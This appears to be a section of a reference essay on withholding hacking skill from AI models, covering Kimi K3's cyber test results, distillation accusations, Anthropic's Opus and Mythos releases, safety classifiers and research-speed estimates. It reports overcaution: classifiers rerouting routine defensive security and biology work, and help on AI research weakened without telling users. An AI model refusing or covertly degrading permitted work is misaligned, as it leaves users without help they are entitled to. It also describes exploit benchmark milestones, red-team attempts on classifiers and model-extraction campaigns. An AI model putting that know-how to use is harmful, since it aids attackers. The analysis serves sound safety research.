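Kimi K3 is the best-known possible example of an outsider's student. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it on July 16, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested the model's hacking ability and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release.

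One test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and records how far the model gets toward a working attack on each. The milestones run from reaching the flawed code and reproducing a crash, through reading and writing memory at will and redirecting the program's execution, to running any code the attacker chooses. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cyber tests a month earlier, and with the most cyber-capable US models. The US average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

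| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

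In the tests, Kimi K3 had less skill than the leading US models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks. One would expect this pattern from a model distilled from a guarded one, but whether Kimi K3 was distilled that way is disputed.

### What Moonshot is accused of

US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, he also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which fall under US export controls. In July, Moonshot denied using distillation to make Kimi K3. OpenAI president Greg Brockman said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

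Anthropic had already made the broader accusation that Moonshot and two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that this amounts to 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with an estimated 6.4 billion tokens in the dataset of example answers used to train DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model. A third of the total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much, which is a large amount of text for fine-tuning. CNAS overstates the difference when it says that even a third would be larger by orders of magnitude.

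The accusations grew in September. Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to it in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. A joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA and the FBI named Moonshot among six Chinese companies that had distilled US models on a large scale. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies said Moonshot had been distilling US models since at least mid-2025 to improve its Kimi models' software engineering and mathematics, through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

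On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt in July to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. It linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but was not sure that all the operators were a single actor. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. The campaign came too late to explain much about Kimi K3. It began at low volume on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, after Moonshot had released the model, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users.

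Outsiders can't check most of this, because the evidence is in the records of companies that compete with Moonshot. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that two of those competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, had pressed US officials to address distillation, and that officials had responded by threatening sanctions on Chinese companies. But several accusers describe the same kind of activity, and the agencies' account goes back a year before Kimi K3. The denial and the accusations may also be compatible, because a company could use Claude's answers for part of a model's training and still say, with some justification, that distillation did not create the model.

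*The distillation panic*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, takes a calmer view, describing the use of closed models for distillation as a long-standing grey area. Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight ones, and Lambert's own institute distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed models. These precedents are relevant to how unusual or blameworthy Moonshot's alleged conduct was, but whether a US model's safeguards carried over to the student depends on the data, not on permission to use it.

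### Whether blocked answers caused the gap

The Decoder suggests that distillation explains why Kimi K3 did well on general tests and badly on exploits. In this account, Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so answers about it would be scarce in the training data. The institutes could see the full ability of the US models only because they tested those models with the safeguards off.

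The mechanism is sound, but switching off the safeguards only showed that the US models have skills the public can't easily reach, not why Kimi K3 lacks them. Even if Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, a classifier need not be the reason exploits are missing. The US agencies list the uses as software engineering, mathematics and general training methods, and a company that asks for help with those subjects will collect few exploits whether or not anyone blocks them.

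Kimi K3 never reached full code execution, which could be because it is missing a subject or because it is weaker in general. If an exploit takes five steps in a row, a model that succeeds at each step 87% of the time completes 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50 of the tasks, or about 20 of 41. With a 50% success rate at each step, a model completes 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, or about 1 of 41, and could easily complete none. This weaker model would reach only about 19% of the milestones on average. If the ExploitBench score is roughly the share of milestones reached, Kimi K3's 32% means that it did better than the weaker model on the early steps and worse on the late ones. That fits the theory of blocked answers, because ordinary repair work seldom includes the late steps, but it fits a simple lack of practice at those steps equally well.

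Open-weight models also trail closed ones in general. In July 2026, shortly before the Kimi K3 results, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best models of February on short tasks and a November model on simulated networks. A model released in mid-July with the same delay would match the best models of mid-December to mid-March. In April, two US models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. With an ordinary delay, Kimi K3 would therefore have matched only models from before those jumps, leaving it well behind the leading US models even if no company had blocked anything. The Decoder notes that the new results fit AISI's pattern.

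This means blocked answers aren't needed to explain the delay, but they may still contribute to it. AISI measured the delay in hacking skill, so any slowdown from blocked answers is already included in the 4 to 7 months. It would be useful to compare this with the delay in subjects that US companies don't block, using tasks of similar length and difficulty. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. GLM-5.2 can't serve as an undistilled comparison either, because the US agencies say its maker, Z.AI, had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

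Even if the delay were longer in blocked subjects, the reason could be that Moonshot put its effort elsewhere. A company with limited computing power has good commercial reasons to train for coding and office work before browser exploits. Chinese models in general come closer to US models on practical software tests than on abstract puzzles. That could be because coding skill is easier to extract from a teacher or because Chinese developers care more about it, and CNAS, which regards distillation as a serious threat, concedes that it can't tell which from outside. CNAS also describes China's industry for building practice tasks and buying expert data as relatively undeveloped. If Moonshot had fewer practice tasks for its model, the shortage would hurt most in long jobs such as exploit writing.

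The tests' limitations explain little of the gap. UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a selection of their tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. AISI says its earlier work probably understated the abilities of open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The same may apply to Kimi K3, but a slight understatement can't explain the gap between 32% and 76%. Bad luck can't explain the missing exploits either, because a model able to complete more than about 7% of such tasks would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 41.

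A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. CNAS explains that nobody outside Moonshot can do this for Kimi K3, because it would require the company's unfinished model, its private data and the distilled answers, and a full-scale run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that owns a strong teacher could isolate the effect of blocking with a smaller test. It would distil the teacher into two identical students, one with the teacher's safeguards on and one with them off, give both the same further training, and compare their ability to write exploits. OpenAI's study has much the same design but varies access to hidden reasoning instead.

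On present evidence, a general delay and less practice are enough to explain most of Kimi K3's shortfall. Blocked answers may have added to it, but nobody has measured by how much. Even if they did, Kimi K3 still learned enough about the subject to get more than halfway through the network attack on average, six steps further than an open-weight model released the month before.

The gap in the table is also wider than the one facing an attacker who can't get past the US models' safeguards. The institutes tested those models without safeguards, but the public gets them with safeguards on. Such an attacker would compare Kimi K3 with whatever hacking a guarded model still permits. AISI notes that once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it.

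## Released models that were not trained on hacking tasks

Among commercial models, Anthropic's 2026 releases come closest to a test of withholding hacking skill. In April, the company gave only selected organisations access to a model that was exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws. Meanwhile, it sold the public other models that it had tried to keep weaker at hacking, mostly by leaving hacking tasks out of their later task training. Anthropic's accounts of its training data mention filtering but do not mention removing text on computer security, so these models were presumably trained on plenty of it.

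### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

The restricted model was Claude Mythos Preview, which selected organisations could use to secure their own software through a programme called Project Glasswing. In a review for the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) estimated that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much the model helps find flaws in practice.

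Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public the same month. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Launches Opus 4.7 AI Model* (2026), the company wanted to test new cyber safeguards on a weaker model before releasing anything like Mythos more widely. It also tried to limit the model's hacking skill more than its other skills, and ITPro quotes Anthropic as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

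It is hard to tell how well the efforts to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skills worked. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to the blogger jcmunera. On AISI's expert-level security tasks, they scored 48.6% and 68.6%, according to The Decoder. But Mythos Preview was generally more powerful, so some gap would have appeared anyway. Measuring the effect of the efforts would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained without them.

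Anthropic used a simpler method for its next two models, Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that the company intentionally avoided training either one on cyber tasks.

Anthropic has not said whether it distilled any of these models from a Mythos model. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a document of test results published with the model, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training material but doesn't name those models. The later card for Mythos 5.1 contains the same phrase, so the phrase is not evidence of anything specific to Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a newsletter article, notes that Anthropic disclosed little about how it built Opus 5.

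A Mythos model may well have written some of Opus 5's training text, since large companies routinely distil their own models. For now, though, Opus 5 is direct evidence about selective training and only indirect evidence about distillation. If a Mythos model did write some of the text, the results suggest what a student model can learn from a dangerous teacher's harmless outputs. If not, they show how much hacking skill comes with general ability.

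### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic tested Opus 5 with its safeguards off and compared it with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

One test is named after OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds malformed input to open-source programs to make them crash. Anthropic used about 830 places where such input enters a program, drawn from 228 projects. The model is given one of these entry points and must find a flaw, with no hint of where it might be, and exploit it as fully as it can. Causing a memory error scores 0.2, writing to memory where it shouldn't scores 0.4, and scores rise to 1.0 for taking over the program's execution.

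Opus 5 scored above zero on 79.4% of the targets, compared with 80% for Mythos 5 and 38.5% for Opus 4.8. It took over the program on 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and none for Opus 4.8. These counts are small, and a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about one time in twenty even if Opus 5 and Mythos 5 were equally good at exploits.

The near-tie in finding flaws also calls for some caution. According to R&D World, Mythos Preview failed to score on 23.3% of targets, so it scored on 76.7%. That puts three models between about 77% and 80%. The remaining targets may be too hard for any of them, in which case the test can't distinguish a good finder of flaws from a very good one.

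The other main test, Firefox 147, starts from crashes that an older model, Opus 4.6, found in that version of the browser. Mozilla has since fixed the flaws behind them. The model being tested has to turn a crash into an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory, which ordinary JavaScript can't do. It gets five tries at each of 50 categories of crash, or 250 in all, with half credit for gaining control of a processor register. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so a success would not be enough to attack a real user.

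The evaluation also included ExploitBench, the Chrome test on which Kimi K3 never completed an exploit, and CyScenarioBench, which simulates attacks with many dependent steps. The security company Irregular built CyScenarioBench, and Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs taken over | 0 | 4 | 13 |
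| Firefox: at least partial success, out of 250 | 172 | 218 | 225 |
| Firefox: working exploits, out of 250 | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The Firefox test supplies the crashes, so it mostly measures how well a model can get from a crash to control of the program. Anthropic nevertheless takes the result as further evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Opus 4.8 finished 22 of the 172 trials in which it got at least halfway (13%), Opus 5 finished 131 of 218 (60%), and Mythos 5 finished 221 of 225 (98%). Opus 5 and Mythos 5 got halfway about equally often, so they differed almost entirely in the second half.

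This is roughly what one would expect from the jobs a model practises. Ordinary repair work includes the early steps of an attack, up to reproducing a crash, but ends with a patch. An attacker has to go further, for instance by arranging memory so that the error overwrites something useful, or by finding addresses that the system has randomised to prevent such attacks. Programmers rarely do these things, so a model without hacking practice would have little occasion to learn them.

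Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, suspects in *Claude Opus 5* that model size also contributes to the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, because the most complex and dangerous tasks benefit most from a bigger model. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as the public version of Mythos 5 and is probably smaller. The cyber chapter of Opus 5's system card does not say whether Mythos 5 was trained on hacking tasks. According to The Decoder, AISI regards hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If that applies to Mythos 5 too, the gap may be due more to size than to hacking training.

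The gap also depends heavily on the test. Opus 5 produced 31% as many full exploits as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59% as many on Firefox and 75% as many on ExploitBench. On simulated attacks against company networks, the difference almost disappeared. In AISI's tests, an early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones, the 32-step attack described earlier, in eight of ten attempts. On a newer simulation with basic defences such as antivirus software, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model. However, it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. AISI judged the three models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks.

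These simulations contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker can get through with persistence and knowledge of how networks work. That fits the idea that Opus 5 mainly lacked skill at building exploits. It also means that leaving hacking out of the training did little to stop automated attacks on small companies, since Opus 5 could carry them out about as well as the model Anthropic kept back.

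### How long the gap lasted

Anthropic trained neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 on hacking, yet Opus 5, released eight weeks after Opus 4.8, produced many more exploits. Working Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, and complete ExploitBench exploits from 2 to 99. Opus 5's success rate on Firefox was 52.4%, compared with the 70.8% that R&D World gives for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release less than four months before Opus 5 reached that rate.

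Opus 5.5 closed the rest of the gap in September. It equalled or beat Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, on every cyber test in the Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5.1 was three weeks old and at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, which was released on June 9, so the Opus line had caught up with Mythos 5 within 15 weeks.

*Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, gives September CyScenarioBench scores of 67.6% for Opus 5.5, 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 53.0% for Opus 5. In July, Anthropic had reported 33.7% for Opus 5. The same model can hardly have improved that much, so the challenges or the set-up must have changed, and only the three September scores can be compared with each other.

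It is unclear whether Anthropic still avoided training on hacking tasks with Opus 5.5. According to the summary of the Opus 5 card, the company had not specifically trained that model for cyber tasks, but the corresponding paragraph for Opus 5.5 doesn't mention this. If Anthropic dropped the restriction, it lasted for two Opus releases. If Anthropic kept it, general training was enough to produce a model that exploits flaws as well as Mythos 5.1. The second possibility would be worse for selective training, because it would mean that a developer can't keep a model weak at hacking for long while improving its programming. It would also suggest that a model's smaller size doesn't limit its hacking skill for long, since Opus 5.5 belongs to the same cheaper class as Opus 5.

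The skill soon appeared in a still cheaper class of model. Sonnet 5 had completed no ExploitBench exploits. Its successor, Sonnet 5.5, came out at the end of September with hacking ability comparable to Opus 5's, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (2026).

A competitor can end the delay sooner. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview, and became the second model to complete an entire simulated attack on a company. Withholding a skill from one company's public models does little to slow attackers who can get it elsewhere, although OpenAI can put safeguards on its own model.

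Mowshowitz predicted in July that keeping models Opus-sized and untrained on hacking "won't work for long" but might give defenders more time. Judging from these releases, the delay seems to be three or four months. How much that helps depends on how quickly software makers can fix the flaws that the stronger model finds in the meantime.

### What it cost in other abilities

Opus 5's scores in other areas show no sign that the lack of training on hacking tasks hurt it. On Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, it more than doubled Opus 4.8's score and beat every other model. On CursorBench, another programming test, it came within 0.5% of the best score of Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, at half the cost per task. It also beat Fable 5 at operating a computer and at completing business tasks from start to finish. According to Mowshowitz, Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's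 own index of general capability, and Fable 5 scored 161.

Part of Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 on Frontier-Bench may be due to safeguards. When a safety classifier blocked a request to either model, Opus 4.8 took over. Fable 5's classifiers intervene much more often, so Opus 4.8, a weaker model, may have done more of Fable 5's work. However, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 was also comparable to Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards, on many tests and ahead on some.

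These results don't directly measure how much performance a model loses without hacking practice, because the models differ in many other ways. Opus 5 was over six weeks newer than Fable 5 and benefited from whatever Anthropic had learned since Opus 4.8. Those improvements could easily hide a loss of a few points. A large loss is less likely, because Opus 5 would hardly have come first on a software engineering test if models needed hacking practice to become good programmers. This is more encouraging than the result from UNDO, which noticeably lowered Gemma's MMLU score, but leaving out some practice before a model is finished, as Anthropic did, is far easier than removing knowledge afterwards.

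The obvious drawback of withholding exploitation skills is that exploits also have defensive uses. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems, need them. A software team with a thousand crashes to fix also needs them to identify which crashes could let someone take control of the machine, since those are more urgent than crashes that only stop the program. Anthropic can lift the restrictions on Opus 5 for a verified professional, but that won't give the model exploitation skills it never learned.

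### One model with two kinds of access

Anthropic took the opposite approach with its strongest models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, are the same underlying model. Approved organisations get Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, which has additional safeguard classifiers. Anthropic has kept this arrangement in later versions. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions states that they have identical weights, and Mowshowitz confirms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November versions are also one model.

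According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building advanced AI. Flagged requests are either refused or passed to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a message about the change. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

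This arrangement requires a weaker model. Opus 4.8 is a convenient substitute because it is a good general assistant that can seldom build a working exploit. When a request about hacking turns out to be harmless, the user still gets a competent answer. Selective training therefore complements classifiers, because the model that was not trained on hacking tasks can handle the requests that Anthropic doesn't want the stronger model to answer.

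Anthropic also put classifiers on Opus 5, since the model's hacking skill was already too great to release it without them. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a language model trained to decide whether to block it. The classifiers let users look for flaws in source code but block exploit writing, penetration testing and searches for flaws in compiled programs. Defenders usually have their software's source code, while attackers more often have only the compiled version.

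Anthropic hired outside testers to try to get past these safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the sample tasks, using prompts written specially for it. 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours, and an automated attacker from Gray Swan completed none in 150 attempts at each. Anthropic doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfect. Someone who got past them on Fable 5 would have access to everything Mythos 5 can do, but on Opus 5 they would have considerably less ability to build exploits.

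The same applies to stolen weights, because a thief would run the model without its classifiers. A model that was never trained on hacking tasks gives more protection, but perhaps not much more, because the thief could do that training. Opus 5 already got at least halfway to an exploit in 87% of the Firefox trials, and a simple program can check whether an attempt has succeeded, which makes automated training easy to set up. A relearning test would show how much training Opus 5 needs to match Mythos 5, but the cyber chapter of the Opus 5 card does not report one.

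### The burden on legitimate users

A classifier has to infer intent from a request, and in computer security an attacker and a defender may send the same one. Anthropic said that Fable 5 rerouted requests to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes users who never ask about security. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that in his first tests Fable 5 rerouted routine defensive work, including incident response and basic forensics.

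Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's.

The missing hacking practice does not explain all of that. Anthropic had also changed the rules to allow searches for flaws in source code and had made the classifiers less likely to block plainly defensive work. By Anthropic's own measurements, the classifiers still caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests as Fable 5's did. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic allowed such searches on that model too, although it was better at hacking than Opus 5. A policy change can therefore reduce the burden without making the model less skilled.

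The skill did make a difference, though. Fable 5.1's classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, and Anthropic said it wanted a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. Opus 5.5 is even better evidence because it has the same written policy as Opus 5 but matches Mythos 5.1 at hacking, and Anthropic again chose a wider margin, at least until it can reduce false alarms. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Opus 5.5 reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* draws the same contrast with the relatively relaxed limits on Opus 5. Customers who upgraded got a model that was better at programming but helped less with security than the one they had in July.

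Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet model with cyber restrictions of this kind, and it passes risky requests to Sonnet 5. In both product lines, the limits on users tightened once the models caught up in hacking ability.

Classifiers have the advantage that a company can switch them off for people it trusts. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals and a similar one for biologists. Anthropic also sells the skill inside a narrower product, Claude Security, which is powered by Mythos 5.1 and available to any company on its enterprise plan. Claude Security scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. None of this would be possible without a model that has the skill. A developer gives up less by leaving hacking out of a public model when it has a stronger model in reserve, and how much less depends on what else the stronger model can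 do.

Classifiers can't protect a model whose weights are published, because anyone running the model can leave them out. The developer can only withhold the skill itself, as the makers of the biological model Evo 2 tried to do by omitting the genomes of certain viruses from its training data. Hacking would be harder to withhold this way. Opus 5 wrote 131 working exploits even though it was not deliberately trained on hacking tasks.

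## Research speed, and what a stronger internal model adds

AI companies do much of their research with their own models. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the new code in Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A company that withholds a skill from all its models may therefore slow its own research as well as its customers' work. A company that keeps a stronger model for internal use can avoid much of that slowdown.

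### How much a missing skill slows the work

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the slowdown. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any study:

speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + fk).

Speed is 1 with the full model, f is the share of working time that needs the skill, and k is how many times longer that share takes when the model lacks it. If a project takes 100 hours with the full model, f = 0.05 and k = 4, then 95 hours stay the same and the other 5 become 20. The project takes 115 hours, so the speed is 100/115 ≈ 0.87, about 13% slower. If f = 0.3 and k = 4, the same project takes 70 + 120 = 190 hours, about 47% slower.

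People can often do the work themselves, which limits k. If people finish a task four times as fast with the full model as they do unaided, and the stripped model doesn't help, k is 4. It could be higher if the stripped model wastes people's time with wrong answers, or if nobody on the team has the skill.

The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. Cunningham (2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate that doubling the speed of 10% of the work raises output by 5.3%, and puts the gain at 6.1% if people can partly change the mix. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, explains that time savings on the old mix of tasks understate the value of AI, because people do more of whatever it speeds up. By the same logic, people whose model has lost a skill will drop some of the tasks that need it, so the formula overstates their loss. If they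 kept spending the same share of their time on each kind of task, a common assumption in economics, their output would be k^(−f) times what it was. That is 7% lower with f = 0.05 and 34% lower with f = 0.3.

Few people at an AI company work on virology, so removing it should hardly affect the company's research. Even if 1% of the work needed virology and took four times as long without it (k = 4), the whole would take only 3% longer. At a vaccine laboratory, the share of work that needs it might be closer to f = 0.3. That share also depends on how much neighbouring biology the developer removes. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complains that Fable 5's users are sent to the weaker Opus 4.8 for a sometimes comically wide range of biology questions. Removing biology that broadly from a model would raise f for anyone whose work is close to virology.

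An AI company has more use for hacking skill, because it must protect its models' weights and check that its agents can't break out of their test environments. But few of its researchers write exploits. Fable 5's results on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, suggest that f can look large while k stays close to 1. According to Digital Applied (2026), in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safety refusal partway through switched the task to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still scored only slightly below Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, on nearly all the coding tests, so Opus 4.8 could evidently finish most of the interrupted work.

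If 80% of an AI company's research needs knowledge of AI itself, however, k = 4 makes the work 71% slower. Greenblatt's imagined model, with little explicit knowledge of AI, might do well at accounting or law, but it would be a poor assistant for AI researchers.

Anthropic withholds some of this knowledge from its customers. One of Fable 5's classifiers detects work on frontier language models, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's estimate that the classifier would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is a tiny share of all traffic, but if those organisations used Claude only as much as the average customer, it would be at least 0.03/0.1 = 30% of their own. They probably use Claude much more than average, which would make the share smaller.

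At first, Fable 5 weakened its help with such work without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic made the intervention visible after researchers objected. Secrecy would have raised k, since users unaware that their assistant was giving weaker help wouldn't know to switch to another one.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Slower researchers do not slow AI progress by the same amount, because progress also depends on computing power. Greenblatt explains the difference in the essay *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He counts AI as making a company's research labour four times as fast if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have its employees work four hours for every hour they work now, without tiring.

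Such employees would think of experiments four times as fast, but would have no more chips to run them on. Greenblatt's rough formula for progress in algorithms is

progress = labour speed^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If labour becomes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress becomes 4^0.55 ≈ 2.14 times as fast. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster labour doesn't affect. Overall progress would therefore be 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 ≈ 1.76 times as fast.

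The same steps shrink the loss from a stripped model:

| Slowdown in | f = 0.05, k = 4 | f = 0.3, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | 13% | 47% |
| Progress in algorithms | 7% | 30% |
| Overall AI progress | 5% | 20% |

A company whose research is 5% slower than an otherwise equal rival's would fall about 18 days behind in a year, and one whose research is 20% slower would fall about ten weeks behind.

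Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He also finds 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, which would change the 20% to 12% or 24%. Researchers also disagree about how far faster labour can make up for scarce computing power. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch AI, which knows of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research and points to an estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. Greenblatt's formula implies an elasticity of 1. The disagreement greatly affects predictions of enormous speed-ups but barely changes the losses here, since an elasticity of 0.7 turns the 30% slowdown in algorithms into 31%.

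### What companies have measured

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research vary widely. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt's guess, which he calls low-confidence, was 1.55 times.

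Kwa (2026), who works at METR, started from a different Anthropic figure. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the usual economic model predicts that research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI may write wordier code and people now write programs they would once have skipped. If AI code were 1.83 times as wordy, a rough figure from an earlier METR experiment, the factor would be only about 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

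METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had increased the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times, but METR gave reasons to doubt gains that large. Self-reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though many of them were new to the tools. METR (2026) found that many developers declined to join a later trial because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too low.

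The most recent figures, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), measure how much staff use AI rather than how much faster they work. By mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also says that computing power limits progress, and that this limit may become more important as others disappear.

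These estimates imply an upper limit on how much output researchers could lose from a missing skill. If AI makes researchers 1.55 times as productive, losing AI altogether would cut their output by 1 − 1/1.55 ≈ 35%, and losing one skill should cut it by less. With Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times, the limit is 60%. The 47% slowdown in the example with f = 0.3 is therefore too high for a typical Anthropic researcher if Greenblatt was right, but possible if Kwa was. The limit has probably risen since then, as the models have improved.

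No published experiment seems to have compared how fast researchers work using a model with one skill removed with how fast their colleagues work using the full version. Such an experiment might be easier to recruit for than METR's trial, since nobody would have to give up AI.

The nearest evidence comes from Opus 5. Anthropic judged it comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, even though Anthropic hadn't trained it on hacking tasks and it was far worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. This fits the idea that AI research seldom requires writing exploits, but it doesn't measure how much research ability, if any, Opus 5 lost by missing that training.

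A dangerous skill can also slow research by making a model harder to use. In August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability, and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, but OpenAI doesn't report whether the replacement experiments were as useful. A version of Astra that was poor at hacking might have avoided the restriction.

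### Why a stronger model makes withholding cheaper

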